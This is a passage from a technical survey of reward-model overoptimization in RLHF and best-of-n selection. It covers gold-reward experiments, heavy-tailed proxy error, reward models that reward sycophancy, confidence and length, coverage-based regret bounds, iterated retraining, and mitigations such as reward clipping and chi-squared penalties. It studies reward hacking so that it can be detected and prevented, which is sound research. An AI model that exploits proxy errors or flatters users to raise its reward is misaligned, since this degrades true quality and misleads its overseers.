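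A hidden tail of disasters does harm under selection only if disasters are overrepresented among high scores. Suppose ordinary outputs have standard normal scores and an average utility of 0.7 times their score, and one output in 10,000 is a disaster with a utility of −1,000. The average utility before selection is −0.1. If disasters have the same score distribution as other outputs, selecting scores above 4 raises the average to 2.9. If disasters instead score one point higher on average, they make up 0.4% of the selected outputs and the average falls to −1.3. A score one point above average is still quite ordinary, and a plot of the scores would look the same in both cases.

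A hidden tail in the error is a bigger problem under a KL budget, because the largest rise in mean error, r(d), depends on the tail of the error itself and can be large even if the reward looks normal. To find such a tail, someone has to examine outputs with ordinary scores and judge how bad the worst ones are. A check that returns only "right" or "wrong" cannot find it, because it counts a disaster the same as a small mistake.

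### Gold-reward experiments

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known gold-reward experiment in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized language models against the proxies. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

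$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and so a weaker decline.

According to the formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. If it peaked at best-of-32 (2.5 nats), for example, the gains would be gone by about best-of-60,000 (10 nats).

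Gao and colleagues noticed that independent normal error could not cause this decline, because when utility is also normal, a higher proxy score always means a better output on average. They concluded that either the error had some other distribution or something besides noise caused the decline. They favored the second explanation, that optimization moves outputs away from the reward model's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

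Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between error and true quality, because the open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They suggest that a policy optimized for high error may trigger features in the proxy that the true utility function counts as undesirable. They also leave open the possibility that the open models have heavy tails they didn't detect, or that OpenAI's models have heavier tails. Neither of these explanations requires error to depend on true quality.

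A decline alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because independent heavy-tailed error also makes utility rise and then fall. But under independence, expected utility never ends below its starting value, so a gold reward that dropped clearly below its starting value would be evidence of dependence. The best-of-n formula does fall below the starting value when extrapolated far enough, but that is weaker evidence than a measured drop.

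Gold-reward experiments can also show how errors depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, responses have independent normal qualities with standard deviation σ, and no policy that learns from M comparisons and has a KL budget of K can gain more than

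$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The best a policy can do is therefore to pick the best of about 2pM responses.

With M = 300,000 and p = 1, the data support at most 13.3 nats of useful optimization, or 6.4 nats if only one response in 1,000 is relevant to each prompt. Doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a formula of this form, in which the gain grows as the square root of log M, explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

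In this model, responses missing from the data are of average quality. A policy that picks them because the proxy scores them too high loses its gains but does no worse than the reference policy. Doing worse than the reference policy would require another cause, such as a feature that the proxy rewards but true utility does not.

A limitation of all these experiments is that the gold model supplies the labels, so the proxy's errors come only from limited data and capacity. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out a further source of error in practice, the mismatch between labels and what people really want.

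### Best-of-n as a contest between right and wrong answers

Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct test, because true utility is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If error is independent of utility, the scores of right and wrong answers have the same distribution apart from a constant shift. If one group's scores are more spread out, error depends on utility.

Yano and colleagues base their theory of best-of-n on this comparison. If the model answers correctly with probability p, n responses contain about np right answers and n(1−p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the top-scoring right answer scores higher than the top-scoring wrong one.

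How accuracy changes as n grows depends on two things, the first of which is how the reward model ranks a typical pair. Adding a second response matters only when exactly one of the two is right, so it changes accuracy by p(1−p)(2q−1), where p is the probability that a single response is right and q is the probability that a right answer outscores a wrong one. Accuracy rises if q is above one half, which for normally distributed scores means that right answers have the higher average score.

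The second is which group has the heavier upper tail. The highest of n normal scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. As n grows, the second term outgrows any fixed difference in averages, so the group with the larger spread eventually has the highest score. Combining the two gives four phases. The last column shows how often each combination of averages and spreads occurred in Yano and colleagues' data.

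| Higher average score | Larger spread | Predicted accuracy as n grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises toward 100% | 18% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls toward 0% | 71% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises toward 100% | 1% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls toward 0% | 10% |

Six reward models scored the 10,000 responses to each of the 2,878 problem-model pairs described in the previous section. Yano and colleagues report averages for each reward model on three combinations of dataset and language model, which gives 18 settings. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger score variance in 16. Both exceptions came from the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model on MATH problems. So on these tasks error depends on true quality, usually in the harmful direction.

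Even when the selected answer is right in the limit of many samples, an imperfect reward model makes the chance of failure shrink slowly. With a perfect checker, that chance is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks exponentially. With normally distributed scores, it shrinks roughly like a power of $n$. If right answers have 1.2 times the spread of wrong ones, the main factor is $n^{-0.44}$, so taking ten times as many samples reduces this factor only to about a third of its value.

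### When more samples start to hurt

For the second row of the table, which Yano and colleagues call reward hacking, they estimate when wrong answers catch up by setting the two approximate maxima equal:

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Here c stands for correct and w for wrong. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the exponent is 1/0.18, or about 5.56, and n* is about 260 samples. The result is very sensitive to both differences. If the averages still differ by 1, n* falls to about 23 when the standard deviations differ by 0.4 and rises to about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2.

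Yano and colleagues describe n* as the point where the highest wrong score catches up, not as the exact best n, though they report that it matched the best n well in their synthetic tests. The match isn't always close. Suppose half of all answers are right, with an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.7, while wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Direct calculation gives:

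| n | Accuracy of best-of-n |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 16 | 77% |
| 260 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 41% |

Accuracy peaks near n = 14, far below the estimate of 260, because it starts to decline well before the two maxima are equal. It falls back to 50% only when n is in the thousands. In this example, the share of right answers rises with the score only up to 1.96, which about 5% of answers exceed. The formula $\sqrt{2\log n}$ overstates the highest of n normal draws. Correcting this would make the estimate even higher, because the average maxima become equal only when n is in the thousands.

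On GSM8K, the average figures for a reward model called RAMO give an n* of about 22. In other cases the turning point is too far away to matter. For the Allen Institute's Llama-based reward model on MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B, the variances are 2.3 and 2.5, so close that n* is far beyond any feasible number of samples. Such distant turning points help explain why overall accuracy kept rising even though 71% of cases fall in the reward-hacking row. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen3, for example, accuracy rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192.

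The results for the largest n depend on few responses. More than half of the batches of 8,192 drawn from a pool of 10,000 will include the highest-scoring response, so accuracy on each problem depends heavily on whether that one response is correct.

### A stopping rule that needs no labels

Yano and colleagues turn the formula into a rule for deciding when to stop sampling. After each new response, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher average as the scores of right answers. Sampling stops once there are at least 32 responses, the lower distribution has the larger spread, and the estimated n* is no larger than the number already drawn. The highest-scoring response becomes the answer.

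The table shows accuracy on the cases where reward hacking occurred.

| Reward model | n = 32 | n = 8,192 without the rule | Up to 8,192 with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The rule prevented part of the decline, but always stopping at 32 would have done better on these cases. On the others, accuracy keeps rising after 32, so stopping there would lose those gains. Across all cases, the rule used 21% to 32% fewer samples and changed accuracy at the largest budget by less than one percentage point, so its main benefit in these tests was saving computation.

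The rule assumes that the scores form two roughly normal groups and that the higher-scoring group contains the right answers. Wrong answers had the higher average in 11% of cases. In most of those cases, the wrong answers also had the larger spread, so the rule did not trigger. In 1.4% of cases, the rule could stop sampling just before accuracy recovered. If the rule triggers only when the averages differ by at least 1, this share falls to 0.4%, and the rule still covers about four fifths of the reward-hacking cases.

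A developer cannot confirm the second assumption from the scores alone, because swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" on every answer would change neither the scores nor how the rule behaves. The developer can apply the rule to new problems without labels, but needs labeled problems of the same kind to know whether the rule is suitable. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks, where answers don't divide into right and wrong, to future work.

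### Systematic errors of current reward models

The comparison of right and wrong answers shows that error depends on quality, but not why. To look for causes, researchers change one feature of a response while keeping its quality fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does this for five reward models, four at or near the top of RewardBench 2 and an older one based on DeBERTa.

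To test the effect of length, they took right answers to GSM8K problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. The older model preferred the long versions, but several newer models more often ranked a wrong answer above a right one when the right one was long. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected, a kind of problem Bu and colleagues had already reported in 2025.

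A simple correlation between score and length can miss this. Skywork's Llama-based model is one of the models that penalize long right answers, but its scores rise with length across RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Longer responses may be better on average, so a test for bias has to keep quality fixed.

Reward models also give higher scores to confident answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored the same wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it was hedged.

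Sycophancy is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues used only questions that each reward model answered correctly without a user's suggestion, then added one to the prompt.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
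| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. The Allen Institute's model gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user, which favors right answers when the user is right and wrong answers when the user is wrong. This bias makes error depend on quality in a helpful direction on some prompts and a harmful one on others. A test that averaged over all prompts could find little dependence even if the model favored wrong answers when users were mistaken.

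Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias by finding and deleting a direction in the model's internal values that represents the feature. This reduced the length and hedging biases, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one percentage point. The method did not work for sycophancy, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models rely on several correlated features, with length most likely to be linked to sycophancy and expressed confidence. Correcting one bias can redirect optimization toward another, so developers should retest for the others after each correction.

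These tests show that a bias exists, but not how much damage it will cause under optimization. When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction and chose the best of 64 answers to GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Most of their tests used questions with known answers.

### Which forms of dependence can be tested

| Form of dependence | Test | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
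| Wrong answers have a wider spread of scores | Compare the scores of right and wrong answers to each problem | Mathematics, programming and factual questions |
| Average quality falls among the highest scores | Average the stand-in by rank within each prompt | Checkable tasks; open-ended tasks, for errors the stand-in doesn't share |
| A known feature raises scores without raising quality | Compare responses that differ only in that feature | Any task where quality can be held fixed, which is easiest with checkable answers |
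| Disasters receive ordinary scores | Label outputs from the whole range of scores for severity | Only for disasters common enough to appear in the sample |
| The proxy and the stand-in make the same mistake | None with that stand-in | Needs a stand-in with different weaknesses |

The test by rank is the most useful for best-of-n because it directly checks the condition that average quality never falls as scores rise. It can be precise with a dataset as large as Yano and colleagues'. The top 0.05% of 10,000 responses is only five, but across 2,878 problem-model pairs that makes more than 14,000. The standard error of their average accuracy would be below one percentage point if the pairs were independent, and somewhat larger in practice because some pairs share a problem.

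On open-ended tasks, people have to judge quality, but they need to see only high-scoring responses. A developer could draw 2,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and score them all with the proxy, which would take about 130 GPU-hours at the rate of the tail measurements in the previous section. For each prompt, people would then compare the highest-scoring response with the one ranked 20th, without knowing which scored higher. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so if people preferred the top response only 45% of the time, the test would usually detect it.

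Such a comparison counts a disastrous response as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one, so labelers should also record how bad each response is. The test also detects only the faults that labelers notice, and a response that scores highly because it is persuasive may persuade them too.

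## Whether a check made before training still holds after it

The tests described so far use outputs from the reference policy, but the developer will release the optimized policy, which produces different outputs. This change in the data is called *distribution shift*. In RLHF the shift is deliberate, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those whose high scores are mistaken. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot guarantee good results by itself. The reward model must also be reliable on the outputs that optimization makes common.

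### Rare outputs and wrongly scored outputs

An output's likelihood under the reference policy does not determine how accurately the reward model scores it. A reward model may correctly give a high score to a proof that the reference policy almost never writes, and it may also overrate flattery that the reference policy often produces. KL divergence depends only on likelihood, so moving toward the rare proof increases it as much as moving toward equally rare nonsense.

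*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a reward model's accuracy matters when likelihood stays the same. In one experiment, four reward models each chose the best of 8,192 answers to GSM8K math problems, generated by the same reference policy, the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The chosen answers were 5.6% less accurate than the reference policy's own with the weakest reward model, and 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% more accurate with the other three. Because the candidate answers came from the same distribution each time, the differences came from the reward models.

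The optimization method also affects how much of an earlier check still holds. Best-of-n leaves g(u), the average true utility at score u, unchanged. A check of g on reference outputs therefore remains valid for best-of-n if it covers scores as high as those of the outputs it will select.

Reinforcement learning can change g before it reaches the optimal policy. Suppose half the responses that score 8 are careful, with a true utility of 8, and half are padded, with a true utility of 4. Then g(8), the average true utility at that score, is 6. If the policy learns padding faster, and 90% of its responses at that score become padded, g(8) falls to 4.4 even though the reward model hasn't changed.

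### A rare response that becomes the favorite

Adapting the three-response example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how little a low average error guarantees. The reference policy still produces A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The adapted proxy scores A and B exactly but gives C a score of 1.0. Its average absolute error is 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.012, compared with 0.20 in the original. The proxy correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy.

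At β = 0.031, the KL-optimal policy produces A and C about equally often and almost never produces B. Nearly every pair of different responses now consists of an A and a C, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The proxy's accuracy has fallen from 92% to almost zero, although the reward model has not changed. As β falls further, the policy shifts to C and true quality drops to 0.4, compared with 0.74 before training.

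Making C rarer improves the average error much more than it improves safety. In the table, A and B share the remaining probability equally.

| Probability of C under the reference policy | Average absolute error | β at which C becomes as common as A | KL divergence if the policy always gives C (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00006 | 0.012 | 9.2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000006 | 0.0076 | 13.8 |

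From the first row to the last, the average error falls by a factor of 20,000, but the β at which C catches up with A falls only by a factor of four. The table describes the exact optimal policy, which a real training run might never reach.

### Regret and coverage

Whether a low average error is enough depends on how good the optimized policy is, which regret measures. Regret is the average true utility of a comparison policy π\*, usually a very good one, minus that of the optimized policy. In the example above, the best policy always gives A, so one that always gives C has a regret of 0.5. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly evaluates a learned reward by the value of the policy it produces, as well as by how well it predicts rewards on the reference policy's outputs.

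Huang and colleagues relate regret to two quantities. One is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on reference outputs, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[X^2]}$, where Q is the reference distribution. The other is a coverage coefficient, which for a policy P is

$$C(P) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\!\left[\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right].$$

The coefficient equals 1 for the reference policy itself and grows as P puts more probability on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. A small coefficient for π\* means that the reference policy already produces the good outputs fairly often, which researchers call good coverage. In the example, the coefficient is 2 for always giving A and 50 for always giving C.

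A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, then limits the average absolute error on the outputs of any policy P:

$$\mathbb{E}_P|X| \le \sqrt{C(P)}\;\varepsilon.$$

Applying this to both π\* and the optimized policy π gives

$$\text{regret} \le \left(\sqrt{C(\pi^*)} + \sqrt{C(\pi)}\right)\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U].$$

Regret is small if the reward model has a small root-mean-square error, the reference policy covers both the optimized policy and π\* well, and the optimized policy scores about as high on the proxy as π\* does. The bound does not require independence or a light-tailed error.

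The bound can be checked on the example, where ε is 0.085. At β = 0.1, the optimized policy has a coverage coefficient of 2.0, so the bound on its regret is 0.24, and its actual regret is 0.06. For the policy that always gives C, the bound is 0.62 and the actual regret is 0.5. The bound at β = 0.1 does not show that training helped, because it is higher than the reference policy's regret of 0.16.

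Poor coverage is a real obstacle, not just a weakness of this proof. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing responses and any coefficient C\* of at least 16 that some policy reaches, there are cases in which the method's regret is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^*}\,\varepsilon$$

compared with a policy whose coefficient is at most C\*. With ε = 0.05, this minimum is 0.125 when C\* is 100 and 0.5 when C\* is 1,600. The method sees only the reward model and the reference policy, so it cannot tell these cases from others in which the high scores are right. The result concerns the worst case, and a particular reward model with the same ε may do much better.

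A limit on KL divergence does not ensure a small coverage coefficient. The policy that raised the probability of a huge power-law error from one in a trillion to one in a thousand had a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats but a coverage coefficient of about a million, so its average error could be up to 1,000 times the root-mean-square error on reference outputs. Huang and colleagues therefore limit the coefficient itself, using a method the next section describes.

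Best-of-n limits the coefficient automatically. If no two outputs have the same score, the coefficient is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The average error among outputs chosen by best-of-100 is then at most about 7 times the root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs. Huang and colleagues show that the choice of n involves a trade-off. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and for rewards between 0 and 1, their upper limit on regret is

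$$\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term falls as n grows because good responses are more likely to be among the candidates. The second rises because the reward model is more likely to choose an overrated one. With the best n, the limit is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so reducing ε by a factor of eight reduces the limit only by a factor of four. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot improve on this rate in general. It can do better if no response is much more common under π\* than under the reference policy.

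Coverage is easy to measure when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose π\* gives only right answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. If the reference policy is right a fraction p of the time, the coverage coefficient is 1/p, so a reference policy that is right 5% of the time has a coefficient of 20. For open-ended tasks, nobody has a complete list of good responses, so the coefficient is much harder to estimate.

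### When a system changes its users

Testing the final policy on a fixed set of prompts may still not be enough, because a deployed system can change the people who use it. This caused the failure in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's recommender simulation, where the algorithm that scored highest on the measure achieved a goal value of 986 out of a possible 56,539, even though the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8.

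Each item in the simulation is a number, and the user is most satisfied by items close to their current taste. That taste is a weighted average of a fixed personal preference and everything the algorithm has recommended so far. After each recommendation, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the algorithm adjusts. The candidate algorithms differ only in how much they adjust.

The measure and the goal use the same formula for satisfaction, and both have the user's personal preference right. They differ only in how quickly the user's taste drifts. The personal preference counts as much as 50 recommendations in the measure, but only as much as 5 in the goal. After 50 recommendations, half of the user's taste still comes from the personal preference according to the measure, but the true share is 9%. An algorithm tuned to the measure can therefore perform badly with the real user.

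The size of the failure depends partly on the formula for satisfaction. Each round scores 1/(0.00001 + gap²), where the gap is the distance between the item and the user's taste. A gap of 0.01 scores about 90 times as much as a gap of 0.1, and a perfect match scores 100,000, more than the best algorithm earned in all 100 rounds. A few near-perfect matches can therefore make up most of the total, and slightly missing them greatly reduces it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

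Their general point does not depend on this formula. A developer usually tests an algorithm ω on a fixed dataset T, but its real performance depends on the data D(ω) that arise once people use it. The choice of algorithm therefore affects both which tasks it will face and how well it handles them, even if it learns nothing after release. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that such feedback might also produce power-law errors, as feedback does in some financial markets and networks, but they do not prove this.

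The same problem could arise with a language model. If users get used to flattery and start to rate it higher, a reward model trained on their later ratings will reward it more. A test on the policy's outputs before release cannot detect this, because it is the users who change. The developer would need to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use the system, or used an earlier version.

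### Repeating the check during training

A developer can repeat the check during training by sampling from the current policy at intervals and scoring the outputs with both the proxy and a stand-in for true utility. Repeated checks are much more likely than a check before training to catch a harmful output that starts out rare, because an output that occurred once in a million samples under the reference policy may have become common by the time it does damage. If it makes up 10% of the current policy's outputs, a sample of 30 will include it about 96% of the time.

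A repeated check detects only problems that have already begun, so it works best when quality declines slowly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell gradually, so a developer would have had time to stop and return to an earlier version. The change can be much more sudden in the example with responses A, B and C. If C occurs once in a million samples, it makes up about 4% of the optimal policy's outputs at β = 0.01 and 97% at β = 0.006. A developer who checked only at β = 0.01 could easily miss how close the policy was to failure.

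Each repeat of the rank comparison described in the previous section would take another 1,000 human judgments and about 130 GPU-hours. Smaller samples are enough to find faults that are already common, so a developer could run small checks often and the full one only occasionally. If the developer uses the results to choose which version to keep, the stand-in becomes a target as well, so the final check should use prompts and labels that played no part in that choice.

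### Retraining on old labels

When a check shows that the reward model has become unreliable, the developer can retrain it, but more comparisons between the reference policy's outputs may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why. A reward model usually cannot represent human preferences exactly, so training on these comparisons finds the version that fits best on average over the reference policy's outputs. Even with unlimited data of this kind, a different version would generally fit the optimized policy's outputs better.

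Their method reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to produce. If $\pi_1$ is the reference policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, a comparison between responses y and y′ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y)\,\pi_i(y')}{\pi_1(y)\,\pi_1(y')}.$$

With these weights, the average loss over the old data equals, in expectation, the loss on new data from the current policy. This requires no new labels. Retraining after every update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues retrained after every 100,000 training samples. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near the latest policy.

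The method was tested on summarization with a one-billion-parameter model and a gold reward model as the judge. Over three runs, the trained model's summaries beat the dataset's own 62.9% of the time with standard training and 73.6% with two retrainings. A separate comparison, with one run per method, shows where the gain came from.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
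| One retraining, KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 68.6% |
| Two retrainings, KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement came from moving the starting point of the KL penalty. The first retraining added only 1.1 percentage points, which is less than the typical difference between runs. One likely reason is that the weights had little effect. Very unequal weights make training unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001. A comparison that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times as likely to produce then gets only about 1.1 times the weight.

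Reweighting also cannot teach the reward model that response C is bad if C never appears in the old comparisons. The method therefore depends on coverage, as do the guarantees of Huang and colleagues.

### Retraining on new labels

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy avoids this limitation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process. In each round, the latest policy produced pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxies had 70 million.

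In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, when each policy started again from the original model, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again once the policy was far enough from the outputs in the training data. Retraining extended the range over which the proxy was reliable but did not remove the limit.

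Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best, but it takes more compute each round. If each round's data takes one unit of compute to train on, four rounds take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units, compared with 4 units when each proxy is trained only on the latest data.

Restarting each policy from the original model was also more reliable than continuing from the latest policy. Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer who waits for a check to fail before retraining may have to discard the policy as well as the reward model.

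Which responses are compared also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares outputs of the reference policy with outputs of the current optimized policy. In the example, this means comparing A or B with C, which reveals the proxy's mistake immediately, whereas comparing two outputs from a policy that always gives C would reveal nothing. The paper proves that such comparisons can limit total regret about as well as choosing the most informative pair of policies each time. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that both policies could still be optimal given the data so far, and that comparing them is nearly as informative as the best comparison available.

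### Each retrained reward model needs its own check

A retrained reward model is a new proxy U with a new error U − V, so earlier measurements of the error's tail and of how the error depends on quality describe the old model. For example, Fein and colleagues found that developers who removed a preference for long answers produced reward models that penalized correct long ones.

Correcting a known mistake may also leave the outcome unchanged. Suppose the retrained proxy correctly scores C at 0.4 but gives 1.0 to a response D, which also has a true quality of 0.4 and occurs once in a million samples. The average error is now 20,000 times smaller. At β = 0.005, however, the optimal policy gives D 99.9% of the time, so true quality is still 0.4. Retraining helps more if a correction also applies to similar responses that nobody has labeled, so the new check has to test for this, among other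 things.

Repeated rounds also increase the chance of missing a problem. If a check misses a serious fault 5% of the time, and four reward models each have one, the chance of missing at least one is 19%, assuming the misses are independent. They may not be, because the same labelers or gold model may miss the same fault every time.

The KL budget in the check also needs updating if each round starts from the latest policy. Suppose the proxy's scores are normally distributed under the original policy, and a developer optimizes twice against the same proxy with the same β, measuring the second KL penalty from the first result. Each step multiplies every output's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, so two steps are equivalent to one with half the β. If each step moves the policy 2 nats from its predecessor, the policy is 8 nats from the original after two steps and 18 after three. A check that covered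 2 nats from the original policy would therefore apply only to the first step, and the developer would have to repeat it on the latest policy's outputs or extend it to the full distance.

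## Replacing a condition that cannot be checked

A developer cannot use a finite sample to establish that the rarest outputs are harmless, or use a stand-in for true utility to find the mistakes that the stand-in shares with the proxy. When a theorem's condition cannot be verified, the developer may still be able to change the reward or the optimization method so that the condition holds by design or is no longer needed. Each change introduces its own condition, which may or may not be easier to check.

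### Clipping the reward

The simplest change is to clip the reward by replacing every score above some ceiling c with c. Kwa and colleagues list bounding the reward as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, since a policy can no longer get an enormous average reward from a few extreme outputs. In the earlier power-law example, a policy gained about 15 points by making errors above 10,000 occur once in 1,000 responses. With a ceiling of 10, the same policy would gain less than 0.01 points.

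As the developer weakens the KL penalty, the optimal policy for the clipped reward approaches the reference policy restricted to outputs at the ceiling c. This is the same as selecting outputs with U ≥ c, so the earlier results for selection at a threshold also give the true utility that the policy approaches for each ceiling.

A low ceiling keeps most of the available gain under power-law error but gives up large gains under normal error. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error the reward model has can use a low ceiling to guard against power-law error.

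The remaining condition is that reference responses at the ceiling are good enough on average, which is much easier to check than a tail. If the ceiling is the 99th percentile of scores, scoring 100,000 reference responses yields about 1,000 at the ceiling for people to label. The scoring takes about 7 GPU-hours at the rate measured earlier.

Clipping has two limitations. Once nearly every response reaches the ceiling, those responses get the same reward, and only the KL penalty keeps them in their original proportions. If that penalty is weak, reinforcement learning may drift toward whichever responses are easiest to produce. Clipping also doesn't help when a disastrous output gets an ordinary score, because it only changes scores above the ceiling.

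### Clipping when the goal itself is heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues object that a clipped reward can misrepresent the goal. Their example is a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping the reward removes the agent's incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Suppose a cautious strategy earns 1 every day. A reckless one earns 2 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the remaining day, for an average of −8.02. If the developer clips daily profit to between −5 and 5, the reckless strategy's average becomes 1.93, and the agent prefers it. A ceiling without a floor would avoid this mistake but could make the agent reject a better strategy. For example, a strategy that loses 1 on 99 days and earns 1,000 on the remaining day averages 9.01, but with a ceiling of 5 its average is −0.94.

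The objection is strongest where most of the value comes from rare successes or where rare losses matter most. It applies less to a reward model that scores single chat answers, because the difference between a very good answer and a perfect one is probably modest. Kwa and colleagues also mention Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1. They think transforming a reward does little harm when the reward was never exactly the intended goal. But clipping does change the objective, because the agent then gets the same reward for a 10-point event as for a 1,000-point one. It is hard to check from samples whether true utility is heavy-tailed, so the developer has to judge this from knowledge of the task.

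### Penalizing rare outputs more strongly

Another option is to keep the reward and replace the KL penalty. For a policy P and reference distribution Q, the chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\!\left[\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right] - 1,$$

which is the coverage coefficient from the previous section minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio P/Q, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, and so rises much more when a policy makes a very rare output common.

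If a developer maximizes $\mathbb{E}_P[U] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(P\|Q)$, the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability under $Q$ by $(U-t)/\beta$ if its score $U$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and never produces it otherwise. The value of $t$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Above the threshold, the multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

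This helps with the adapted three-response example, where the proxy scores A and B correctly at 0.9 and 0.6 but gives C, the worst response, a score of 1.0. The table shows how weak each penalty must be before C becomes as common as A. The two columns use different units, so only the changes from row to row can be compared between them.

| Probability of C under the reference policy | β with a KL penalty | β with a chi-squared penalty |
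|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.031 | 0.0042 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0076 | 0.0000002 |

Making C 20,000 times rarer lowers the critical β by a factor of only four with a KL penalty, but by a factor of about 20,000 with a chi-squared penalty. A low average error on reference outputs therefore offers much more protection with the chi-squared penalty. Neither penalty prevents failure if β goes to zero, because both policies then always give C.

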